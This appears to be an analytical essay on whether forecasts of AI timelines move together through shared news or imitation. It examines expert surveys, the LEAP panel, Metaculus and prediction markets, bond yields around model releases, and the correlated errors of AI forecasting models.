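AI Impacts found that the form of the question had a stronger influence on its respondents. It randomly assigned them to give either the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 2023, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. So the two groups disagreed about whether HLMI was more likely than not within 20 years. The groups were large and AI Impacts had assigned people to them at random, so a real difference in beliefs can't plausibly explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when forecasts were 57% shorter if researchers gave years instead of probabilities.

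These researchers shared an anchor, a number from which many forecasters start their estimates. Someone who sees "within 10 years" and "within 40 years" may treat 10 as soon and 40 as late, then give the first a low probability and the second a high one. Someone who has to supply the years must start from something else. AI Impacts doesn't know which version of the question is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

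The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour is wider still, at 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Yet the two milestones are nearly the same, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job better and more cheaply too.

The questions did differ in ways that might matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the question about full automation first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Spending several minutes on difficult cases may have made full automation harder for them to imagine. AI Impacts also suspects that some people considered physical work when answering one question but not the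 other, or, despite its instructions, considered when employers would adopt the machines.

Respondents seem to be less sensitive to how demanding the milestone is. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave a new sample an easier definition, which only required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060, no earlier than the equivalent date for the stricter definition in 2016.

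These wording effects suggest that many respondents worked out an answer on the spot instead of repeating a date they had borrowed from someone else. A researcher with a borrowed date, such as 2040, could answer either version consistently, with about 17 years or a bit more than 50% within 20 years. If most respondents had done this, the wording would have made little difference.

The forecasts were still not independent, because everyone who saw the same version of a question was pushed in the same direction. Adding respondents doesn't remove that shared error. About 850 people answered each version of the HLMI question. If their dates had a standard deviation of 30 years, chance differences in who took part would move each group's mean by only about one year. The difference in wording moved the combined forecast by 17 years. Averaging the two versions helps if one makes the dates too early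 and the other makes them too late, but nobody knows whether they do.

The wording affects the change between rounds much less than the date in any one round. AI Impacts used both versions in 2022 and 2023, so most of the effect cancels when we subtract one date from the other. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, about 2057, was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022. We can therefore be fairly confident that researchers' forecasts moved earlier after ChatGPT, but much less confident that "2047" describes what they believed.

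### Asking the same people again

LEAP avoids one of the main weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys by returning to the same people. It runs monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panelists also write reasons for their forecasts, which researchers can compare with the numbers.

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave, which it had run in summer 2025. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level.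 Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The year in the question stayed at 2040 and the panelists were the same, so neither a moving deadline nor a new sample can explain these changes.

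The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The institute had published the first set of answers, so superforecasters could have seen the experts' forecasts and deferred to them. But the experts' average rose, and it would have fallen if the two groups had only been moving towards each other. This suggests that news pushed both groups up.

The figures fit at least two explanations. In the first, news raised both groups' forecasts by the same amount, about 0.30, and each group also moved about 0.10 towards the other, which increased the superforecasters' rise and reduced the experts'. In the second, neither group influenced the other, and superforecasters reacted more strongly to the news, perhaps because they had expected less from AI to begin with.

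The public's forecasts changed much less than those of the other two groups, so they ended up further from both, and the three groups did not converge. Members of the public may have followed AI less closely or found the new systems less relevant to 2040.

Over the nine months, 15% of panelists raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If they had all followed one piece of news or one leader, we would expect fewer large moves in opposite directions. Some of the movement may be noise, since few people would give exactly the same probabilities nine months later even if nothing had happened.

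Panelists agreed more on which level was most likely. The share of experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the same level replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common first choice among superforecasters. The averages, which changed less, are a better guide to how far opinions moved, because a panelist's first choice can change after a tiny shift in probabilities, such as when two levels go from 41% and 39% to 39% and 41%.

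### Disagreement within the panel

Experts on the panel still disagree widely about some questions. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. These experts could read the same papers and test the same models. If they had been herding strongly towards one consensus, their answers could hardly have stayed this far apart.

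The spread is much weaker evidence against mild herding. In the model by Jia, Keppo and Satopää, an average weight of 0.19 on staying close to others reduces the spread of forecasts by about a tenth when public and private evidence are equally good. Applied loosely to this question, that would mean the gap would have been 57 points without herding instead of 51. Nobody could detect that difference from the 51-point gap alone, because the gap without herding is unknown.

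Experts could also herd within camps. If those who expected rapid progress listened mainly to one another, and the sceptics did the same, copying would make each camp more uniform without narrowing the gap between them. The panel's published reasons might help detect this, for instance if many people on one side gave the same argument with the same mistaken figure.

### A question about other panelists

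A dispute about another LEAP question shows how a question's wording can encourage people to think about the consensus. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cancer cures by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

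The institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. A reader objected that the summary had misreported the answers, and the institute later revised its account of the result.

A predicted share and a probability can be very different. Suppose Nina is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of panelists will call rapid. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose that scenario. Omar thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. His average prediction is also 23%, so readers can't tell from the answers that the two expect very different futures.

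The question also rewards guessing what others will think. Suppose Priya is 90% sure that AI in 2030 will match the rapid scenario, but she expects half the panel to choose the moderate scenario anyway because they read the part about cancer cures very strictly. To be accurate, she should answer 45%. Her answer depends as much on the other panelists' standards as on her own view of AI. Panelists who thought carefully about one another would give similar answers even if their independent impressions were far apart.

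This is still better than asking panelists to guess one another's present forecasts. The panel will vote in 2030, after seeing several more years of progress, so a panelist who copies today's median won't necessarily do well. Today's forecasts matter only as far as they indicate how people will judge the evidence later.

The institute used a related approach in the eighth wave, when it asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Because a majority either agrees or doesn't, the answer is a probability, which removes the confusion between Nina's view and Omar's. The definition is also more precise. AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

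Panelists still have to predict one another's standards, and a small error in that prediction can now change their answers a lot. If Priya is 90% sure that such a system will exist and expects 60% of the panel to recognise it, she answers 90%, but if she expects only 40% to do so, she answers nearly zero.

A vote is a practical way to settle a question that has no official judge. But researchers studying herding would learn more if the institute asked each panelist for both their own probability that a system meeting the definition will exist and their prediction of the vote. The researchers could then see whether panelists' beliefs about AI were converging or only their expectations of how the panel would vote.

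### Separating news from imitation with random timing

The eighth wave came close to a natural experiment. On 8 May, with three days left for panelists to answer, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Researchers could compare answers from before and after that date, but panelists chose when to respond. Those who answered in the last three days may have been busier or less interested than the others, so any difference between the groups might not be due to METR's result.

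Random timing would solve this problem. The organisers could give each panelist a randomly chosen two-day period in which to answer, with these periods spread over every month. They wouldn't need to know when a company was about to release a new model, because whenever it did, the panelists who had already answered would be a randomly chosen group.

Suppose the average probability that AI will automate programming by 2030 is 40% among panelists who answered just before a release and 46% among those who answered in the next two days. Two weeks later the average is 52%, and several well-known forecasters have meanwhile published earlier dates for automation. The first six-point rise is probably mostly a response to the release itself, because people had little time to learn what others thought. The second rise could come from imitating other forecasters, but it could also come from trying the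 model and reading the first independent tests.

The organisers could separate these by showing the panel's updated median to a random half of the last group. Some panelists may already have copied from elsewhere, so the organisers should also ask whose forecasts each panelist has read since the release.

The direction of individual changes would also help distinguish a response to news from imitation. Good news about AI should raise most people's probabilities, whether they started high or low, while imitation should raise low probabilities and reduce high ones. Noise can produce the same pattern as imitation, but researchers could estimate its effect from panelists who answered before the release and subtract it.

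Such a study would need a fairly large panel, but surveying the same people more than once makes it feasible. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, researchers would need about 560 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. They would need only about 107 per group if they also had each person's earlier forecast and it had a correlation of 0.9 with the new one. Of LEAP's experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both the first and eighth waves, enough for two groups of that size but not three.

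## Do public forecasters, Metaculus users and traders revise together?

Survey respondents and panelists answer on the organisers' timetable, but public forecasters revise whenever they think the news calls for it. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts revisions from 15 sources between 2023 and April 2026. Thirteen are named people, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other two are the Metaculus community prediction and FutureSearch itself, a company that builds forecasting tools. The chart includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise dates, with ranges of uncertainty, for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

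From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

These forecasters weren't all predicting the same thing. FutureSearch admits that its definition fits some of them only loosely, and the Metaculus question requires robotic skills as well as cognitive ones. Comparing different people's dates is therefore risky. Comparing the directions of their revisions is safer, although a few people also changed their definitions between forecasts.

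The agreement in early 2026 is less surprising if the forecasters were already likely to move earlier, or if some of them moved together. If eight people revised independently, and each was equally likely to move earlier or later, the probability that all eight would agree is (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%, because the first can go either way and the other seven have to match. If each instead had a 70% chance of moving earlier, the probability would be about 6%. If the eight belonged to three groups whose members always moved together, and each group was equally likely to move either way, it would be one in four. Some of the people on the chart, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, are close colleagues.

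The revisions were probably not independent. Eight people could all move their forecasts earlier because they read the same METR result or because they read one another. Knowing who moved first would help, but FutureSearch rounds every forecast to one of four dates (about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026). If one person revised in February and seven followed in March, the chart would look the same as if all eight had revised on one day. People who saw nothing new also had little reason to publish a forecast, so we don't know how many kept their forecasts unchanged.

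The changes of direction are evidence against an information cascade, a kind of copying in which people would have kept following the early dates forecast in 2023 and 2024 whatever they learned in 2025. These forecasters responded to something new, though for some of them it may have been a colleague's change of mind.

### The Metaculus questions on AGI

Metaculus users have been forecasting two versions of AGI since 2020. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, is when a single system will be able to do several things an educated person can, such as solving the maths problems in a US university entrance exam and exploring a difficult video game. The harder question, on "general" AI, also requires expert knowledge in many fields, robotic skills, and passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the system as a machine.

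The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the community predictions from soon after GPT-4's release and from about a year earlier. Later figures come from Metaculus' own pages and, for early 2026, from copies stored by Longterm Wiki.

| When | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | Mid 2057 | October 2042 |
| Spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
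| December 2024 | January 2032 | December 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

The Metaculus date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier in roughly one year. Users began revising their forecasts months before ChatGPT came out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines another Metaculus question, on the probability of human-level AI before 2040. That probability rose steeply from January to June 2022, rose again after ChatGPT's release that November, and stayed above 95% from the autumn of 2023.

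Google and DeepMind published several striking results in the first half of 2022, including Gato, a single system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. A Metaculus forecaster reported moving from 2034 to 2026 on the easier question because Gato combined the skills that question required, and added that they also tended "to defer somewhat to the community". Both news and copying can therefore affect the same person's forecast.

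The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022 could have read the same papers, but their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was still 2060. So Metaculus users weren't just following the researchers. They may have paid closer attention to new results or been quicker to follow one another.

Metaculus' date for general AI hardly changed for 20 months after the spring of 2023, even though OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview. It then moved 21 months earlier between the December 2024 and February 2025 figures, a period in which OpenAI released o3-mini, on 31 January. By February 2026 the date had slipped by three years, despite the releases of Claude 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. By mid-March it was moving earlier again, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates did that spring. The latest Metaculus figure, November 2030, is still later than the one from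 February 2025.

Forecasters already expect new models to be better, so a release doesn't necessarily move their predicted date for general AI earlier. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast before and after 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The median moved earlier for 17 of the dates and later for 13, a split that would be unsurprising if each release were equally likely to move it either way.

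Some of the moves to later dates don't require bad news. Suppose a forecaster thinks that weakly general AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given month. Their median is always about 23 months away, so it moves one month later with every month that passes without such a system. Forecasters who reason this way will all move later at the same pace, which an observer could mistake for herding. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has drifted in roughly this way, from January 2026 in spring 2023 to December 2026 in December 2024 and September 2027 in the latest figure. The passage of time could also explain about one of the three years by which the date for general AI moved later between February 2025 and February 2026, but the other two must have had a different cause.

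### How few people can move the community prediction

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. When N people have forecast, the newest k of them have approximately this share of the total weight:

Share of the newest k = 1 − e^(√(N−k) − √N).

About 1,900 people have answered the question on general AI. By this formula, the newest 59 forecasts have half the weight, and the newest 44 have about 40%. Suppose for simplicity that everyone enters a single date. If 44 people now entered very early dates, the community prediction would jump to a date earlier than about five-sixths of the other forecasts, by weight.

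In early 2025, the community prediction moved to a date 21 months earlier. Metaculus counted 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and 1,499 in February 2025. If the 62 newcomers had all answered after everyone else, they would have had about 56% of the weight and could have caused the whole change even if none of the first 1,437 people had revised their forecasts. Some of those people surely did revise, which would have reduced the newcomers' share, but we can't tell from the published median how much of the change came from each group.

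Metaculus has a good reason to favour recent forecasts, since someone who last answered in 2021 hadn't seen GPT-4. But the people who log in after an impressive release may be the ones it impressed most. If so, the median would move too far at first and drift back as others returned to the question.

Users can also see the community prediction before they enter their own. One user complained, in *Why do Metaculus and Manifold display the community*, that this made it hard to practise forecasting without anchoring on the community's number. Metaculus lets some users hide the prediction and hides it from everyone for a while after a question opens, but the AGI questions have been open for six years, so that initial period is over.

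If people do rely on the displayed number, the community prediction will respond to news too slowly. Suppose a breakthrough changes everyone's independent impression from 2050 to 2030, but each person enters a date halfway between their impression and the displayed median. The first people to revise enter 2040. Once their forecasts bring the median to 2040, the next group enters 2035, and the group after that enters 2032 or 2033. These successive revisions would look like responses to a series of discoveries, even though there had been only one.

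### Does the community prediction move predictably?

With this kind of copying, a rise in a probability would tend to be followed by another rise. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports a test of this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. The author attributes this to noise. If one careless forecast pushes the median up, the next few tend to bring it back. On the questions with the most forecasts, where noise matters less, the median had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. This tendency vanished over two days, and the author was not entirely convinced that it existed.

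So Metaculus users don't seem to rely on the displayed number so heavily that the median takes weeks to reflect news. This test could miss milder copying, because the momentum caused by copying and the reversals caused by noise would partly cancel.

Charles Dillon's *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* looked for herding in another way. Critics had said that the site's points system rewarded lazy users for entering something close to the median. If later forecasters did this, forecasts should converge as more people answered. Across 626 resolved yes-or-no questions, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 22 percentage points when four people had answered and 21 points when 32 had.

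That is good evidence that herding doesn't increase as a crowd grows, but weaker evidence that herding doesn't happen. If every forecaster after the first few moved a third of the way to the median, the spread would be too narrow from the start and then stay about the same. In the comments on Dillon's analysis, another researcher reported that users like to enter exactly the median, even when it isn't a round number.

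*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also applies Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. It covers 5,335 questions as they stood in March 2023, 199 of them about AI, and uses the second half of each question's life. On average, forecasts moved 25% more than uncertainty fell. On AI questions they moved 52% more, which would suggest overreaction or noise, but the author found neither excess statistically significant.

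That conclusion comes from averaging the p-values for each question, which is not a very good way to combine them. If forecasters were rational and the test were exact, the p-values would average 0.5. The average for AI questions was 0.41, which is low for 199 questions, although the test is only approximate for a single question. AI forecasts may therefore show some excess movement. Even if they do, it could come from a few heavily weighted forecasters rather than from copying.

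### When should forecasters expect to change their minds?

FutureSearch ends its account of the revisions by saying that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next, but that it has a feeling about the direction anyway. In a May 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this common rule is wrong. People can often predict the direction of their next revision, but if they are consistent, they can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average.

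Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. They can be 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point, but there is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. Similarly, suppose Mina gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and is 90% sure that next year's models will raise this to 33%. To be consistent, she must think that disappointing models would lower it to 3%, since 0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 3 = 30. If she can't imagine any result that would lower it that far, her 30% is already too low.

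The same reasoning limits how far people can expect their forecasts to move. If someone's probability is p, and there is a chance q that it will ever be at least x times as high, then p must be at least q × x × p, so q can't be more than 1/x. A person who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think it at most 50% likely that their forecast will ever reach 10%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 50%.

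Carlsmith's main concern was the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and one example was a mistake in Carlsmith's own earlier report. The report put that risk at 5% by 2070 and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of just under 8% if the systems exist. Carlsmith realised that anyone looking at such systems would probably be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low.

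The argument also applies to people who wait for others. Carlsmith imagines someone who gives a claim a probability below 0.1% because no leading journal has published a paper supporting it. If they think there's a 10% chance that one will, and such a paper would take them above 1%, they should already be above 0.1%. Likewise, a forecaster who plans to adopt next year's community prediction, and expects it to be earlier than this year's, should move their own forecast earlier now. If everyone who deferred did this, their forecasts would follow the leaders' more quickly, making it even harder to tell deference from a shared response to news.

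Some steady drifts are reasonable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, which came from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. A mile on, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, which will raise the risk to 10%, so they can predict at the start that they will probably become more worried. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks a war might interrupt the supply of AI chips should expect to raise their probability of AGI by 2035 slightly after each peaceful year. All forecasters who share this view will raise their probabilities together.

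A reader replying to *Predictable updating about AI risk* gave another example, citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on why financial markets' forecasts of interest rates can be wrong in the same direction for years. When a trend changes slowly, people need a long time to learn whether the change is permanent, and in hindsight their revisions look predictable.

Forecasters could repeatedly revise their views of AI progress in the same direction without copying each other. Suppose they all give a 10% chance that AI progress has permanently sped up. Each quarter, the new models have an 80% chance of looking impressive if it has and a 40% chance if it hasn't. A rational forecaster would raise the probability of a speed-up to 18% after one impressive quarter, and to 31%, 47% and 64% after two, three and four in a row. None of the forecasters could have predicted these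 revisions, because at the start there was a 56% chance that the first quarter's models would be unimpressive, which would have lowered the probability to about 4%.

### What prices on prediction markets add

A trader who thinks a price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. In principle, this gives people a reason to find out things that other forecasters don't know, and gives more influence to those confident enough to risk more money. But traders can also profit by copying other forecasts. Suppose a market on AGI by 2035 has a price of 40%, and Metaculus gives the same event 60%. Someone with no opinion about AI could buy until the price reached 60%. A reader who then saw both sources at 60% would have only one independent estimate.

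Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and uses the same criteria. It had only 23 traders and an expected year of 2036.04 in December 2025, exactly as in April. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus median shifted later by about three years. The Manifold traders had apparently stopped trading, so they neither repeated the community prediction nor added anything to it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had seven traders betting on whether the first system to satisfy the Metaculus criteria will deserve to be called AGI. That market can't pay out until Metaculus resolves its own question. By contrast, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, which would pay out within months, had 316 traders and a price of 5% in April 2025.

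Long waits discourage trading even when people disagree with the price. Suppose a share pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and Lou gives this a 60% chance. If Lou could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the share is worth only 0.60/1.04¹⁰ = $0.41 today. A share that pays if AGI hasn't arrived is worth 0.40/1.04¹⁰ = $0.27, so Lou would buy one only if the price of the first share were at least $0.73. If the first share's price is between 41 and 73 cents, Lou buys neither. The price could therefore be 45 or 70 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 60%. If the same shares paid out after one year, the range would be only 58 to 62 cents. Exchanges can narrow the range by paying interest on traders' tied-up money.

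Manifold's users trade with play money, which softens this problem but doesn't remove it, since they could still use that money for bets that pay sooner. They may also care less about being right. Kalshi and Polymarket users trade with real money. TechBullion reports that in January 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%, and that Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. It says these prices "tell a similar story" to Metaculus, where the community gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

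The similarity is hard to interpret. Those Metaculus figures imply around a 30% chance that anybody builds AGI by 2030, and the chance that OpenAI does can't be higher. Kalshi's 40% must therefore reflect an easier definition, a real disagreement, or something about the market other than traders' beliefs. Traders couldn't simply have copied the Metaculus number, so the Kalshi price is probably more independent than the one on Manifold's mirror market. But a single pair of prices can't show whether traders revise at the same time as public forecasters. We would need a long series of prices from a busy market to test that.

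### Bond traders

Few traders in the US government bond market, one of the busiest in the world, are likely to follow AI forecasters closely. Andrews and Farboodi used this market to test whether investors take seriously the idea that AI could transform the economy. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. According to standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should therefore raise yields after inflation, because borrowers must offer more to attract savings.

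According to MIT Sloan, the study's first version covered 15 dates on which five AI companies released major models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, and four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. They used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years.

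Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. Changes this large were rare around random dates in the shorter window (p = 0.039, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond) but more common in the longer one (p = 0.13), so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

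Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI had moved earlier afterward. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it had. Around the other 13, the changes in yields were smaller and could easily have been due to chance. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between changes in the Metaculus date and changes in the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 0.61. In the longer window, it fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant.

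This is some of the best evidence that AI forecasters and outsiders respond to the same news. Bond traders probably weren't copying Metaculus users, and it's hard to imagine anyone basing an AGI date on bond yields. The result held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they left out any single release.

But the 30 releases don't provide 30 independent comparisons. Sixteen were in 2025, and some came within a day or two of each other. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, so almost all the bond yields and Metaculus forecasts in one comparison are also in the other. The rank correlation test shuffles the releases as if they were independent, which probably makes the match look more certain than it is.

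We also can't translate the change in yields into an AI timeline, because economists disagree about why yields fell when, in theory, they should rise. In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, it may have lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either a catastrophe or an age of abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to almost 1.5 points of growth or three points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

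Other explanations are compatible with investors expecting faster growth. If the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, those who hold safe bonds may expect to be worse off and save more. Or the gains may go to rich households, which save a larger share of what they have and need somewhere to invest it. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If that were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. They also found little in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which might be expected to respond more strongly to AI news than government bonds do.

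The difference between the two groups of releases is also puzzling, because disappointing releases should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really disappointing. Around the 13 releases after which general AI seemed further away, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95% after that and had little room to rise.

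Bond yields may depend more on who releases a model, and how, than on how soon people think AGI will arrive. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If that holds up, bond traders and Metaculus users may be drawing conclusions about quite different things from the same releases.

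## Do forecasters who consult AI models end up with the same errors?

Forecasters now have good reason to ask an AI model for a second opinion. AI systems are probably now as accurate as superforecasters on a public set of test questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. But if many forecasters ask the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes, their errors may become more alike even if they never see one another's forecasts.

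### Three models on the same questions

Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three 2024 models from different companies. The questions covered many subjects, such as geopolitics, health and economics, so the results aren't specific to forecasts of AI. A model's error on a question was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

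The mean pairwise correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula for the effective number of forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the value the formula approaches as the number of models with this correlation increases.

The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't explain the correlation.

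Both figures are far above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which Spiro credits to a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Spiro did not measure the correlation between individual people's errors on these 568 questions, so the figures may not be comparable. On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated because they share mistakes of judgement, but also because the same chance outcome affects them all. For example, if every question has a 50% chance of yes, and two people each miss this by ten points, up or down at random and independently of each other, then each person's error has a variance of 0.26. Of that, 0.25 comes from the outcome, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

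Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The community prediction had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If nobody could have done better than the community, all of that 0.084 was due to luck, and the correlation between the remaining parts of the models' errors was about 0.5. Averaging can't remove error due to luck, so 1.2 still correctly measures how much the three models' average improves on one of them, but it makes the models' judgement look more uniform than it was.

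Spiro suggests that the models err together because they have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of the last explanation. It compared models before and after a training step that teaches them to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This step raised the error correlation between repeated runs of a small model from 0.56 to 0.80, and of a larger one from 0.47 to 0.75. The correlation between small models from different developers was 0.40. The models had to choose between a true and a false answer, often about a popular misconception, so the figures may not apply to forecasting.

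### Did ChatGPT change the community prediction?

Spiro's second study covered 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community prediction before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023. The predictions had tended to move towards the forecasts of the three models, with a correlation of 0.20. But they could have done so just because people were getting closer to the truth, so Spiro estimated

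Change in prediction = a + b × (outcome − earlier prediction) + c × (models' forecast − earlier prediction).

The coefficient c measures any movement towards the models' forecasts beyond the movement towards the truth. Spiro estimated it at 0.023 (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the community prediction was 40% before ChatGPT and the models' forecast was 60%, a coefficient of 0.023 would raise the prediction by about half a percentage point, and the upper bound of 0.073 would raise it by about 1.5 points.

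Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced people, but the study was too small to rule it out. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that detecting such an effect reliably would take about 500 questions.

The timing is a more serious weakness. Nobody could have consulted these three models in February 2023, because their developers hadn't released them yet. ChatGPT was available, but it was only about two months old. The study could detect people following ChatGPT only if ChatGPT's forecasts resembled those of the later models. The community median would also barely move if only a few people copied ChatGPT's forecasts.

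In the third study, Spiro tested whether people and models overestimated on the same subjects by comparing their average errors in five subject areas. The correlation between the models' averages and the Metaculus community's was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had inherited human biases from their training data, and that Metaculus users may later have learned to correct for those biases.

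Five pairs of numbers are too few to support much of this. The usual 95% confidence interval is −0.04 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.93 to 0.80 for the second. The averages also come from very few questions. Only six health questions resolved after ChatGPT's release, so a different outcome on one of them would have changed the community's average error by 17 percentage points. The early resemblance depends heavily on technology, and without that category the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. Both the models and the community were about 25 points too high on technology, but only 16 of the community's forecasts in that category came from before ChatGPT.

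### Newer models and tournament bots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

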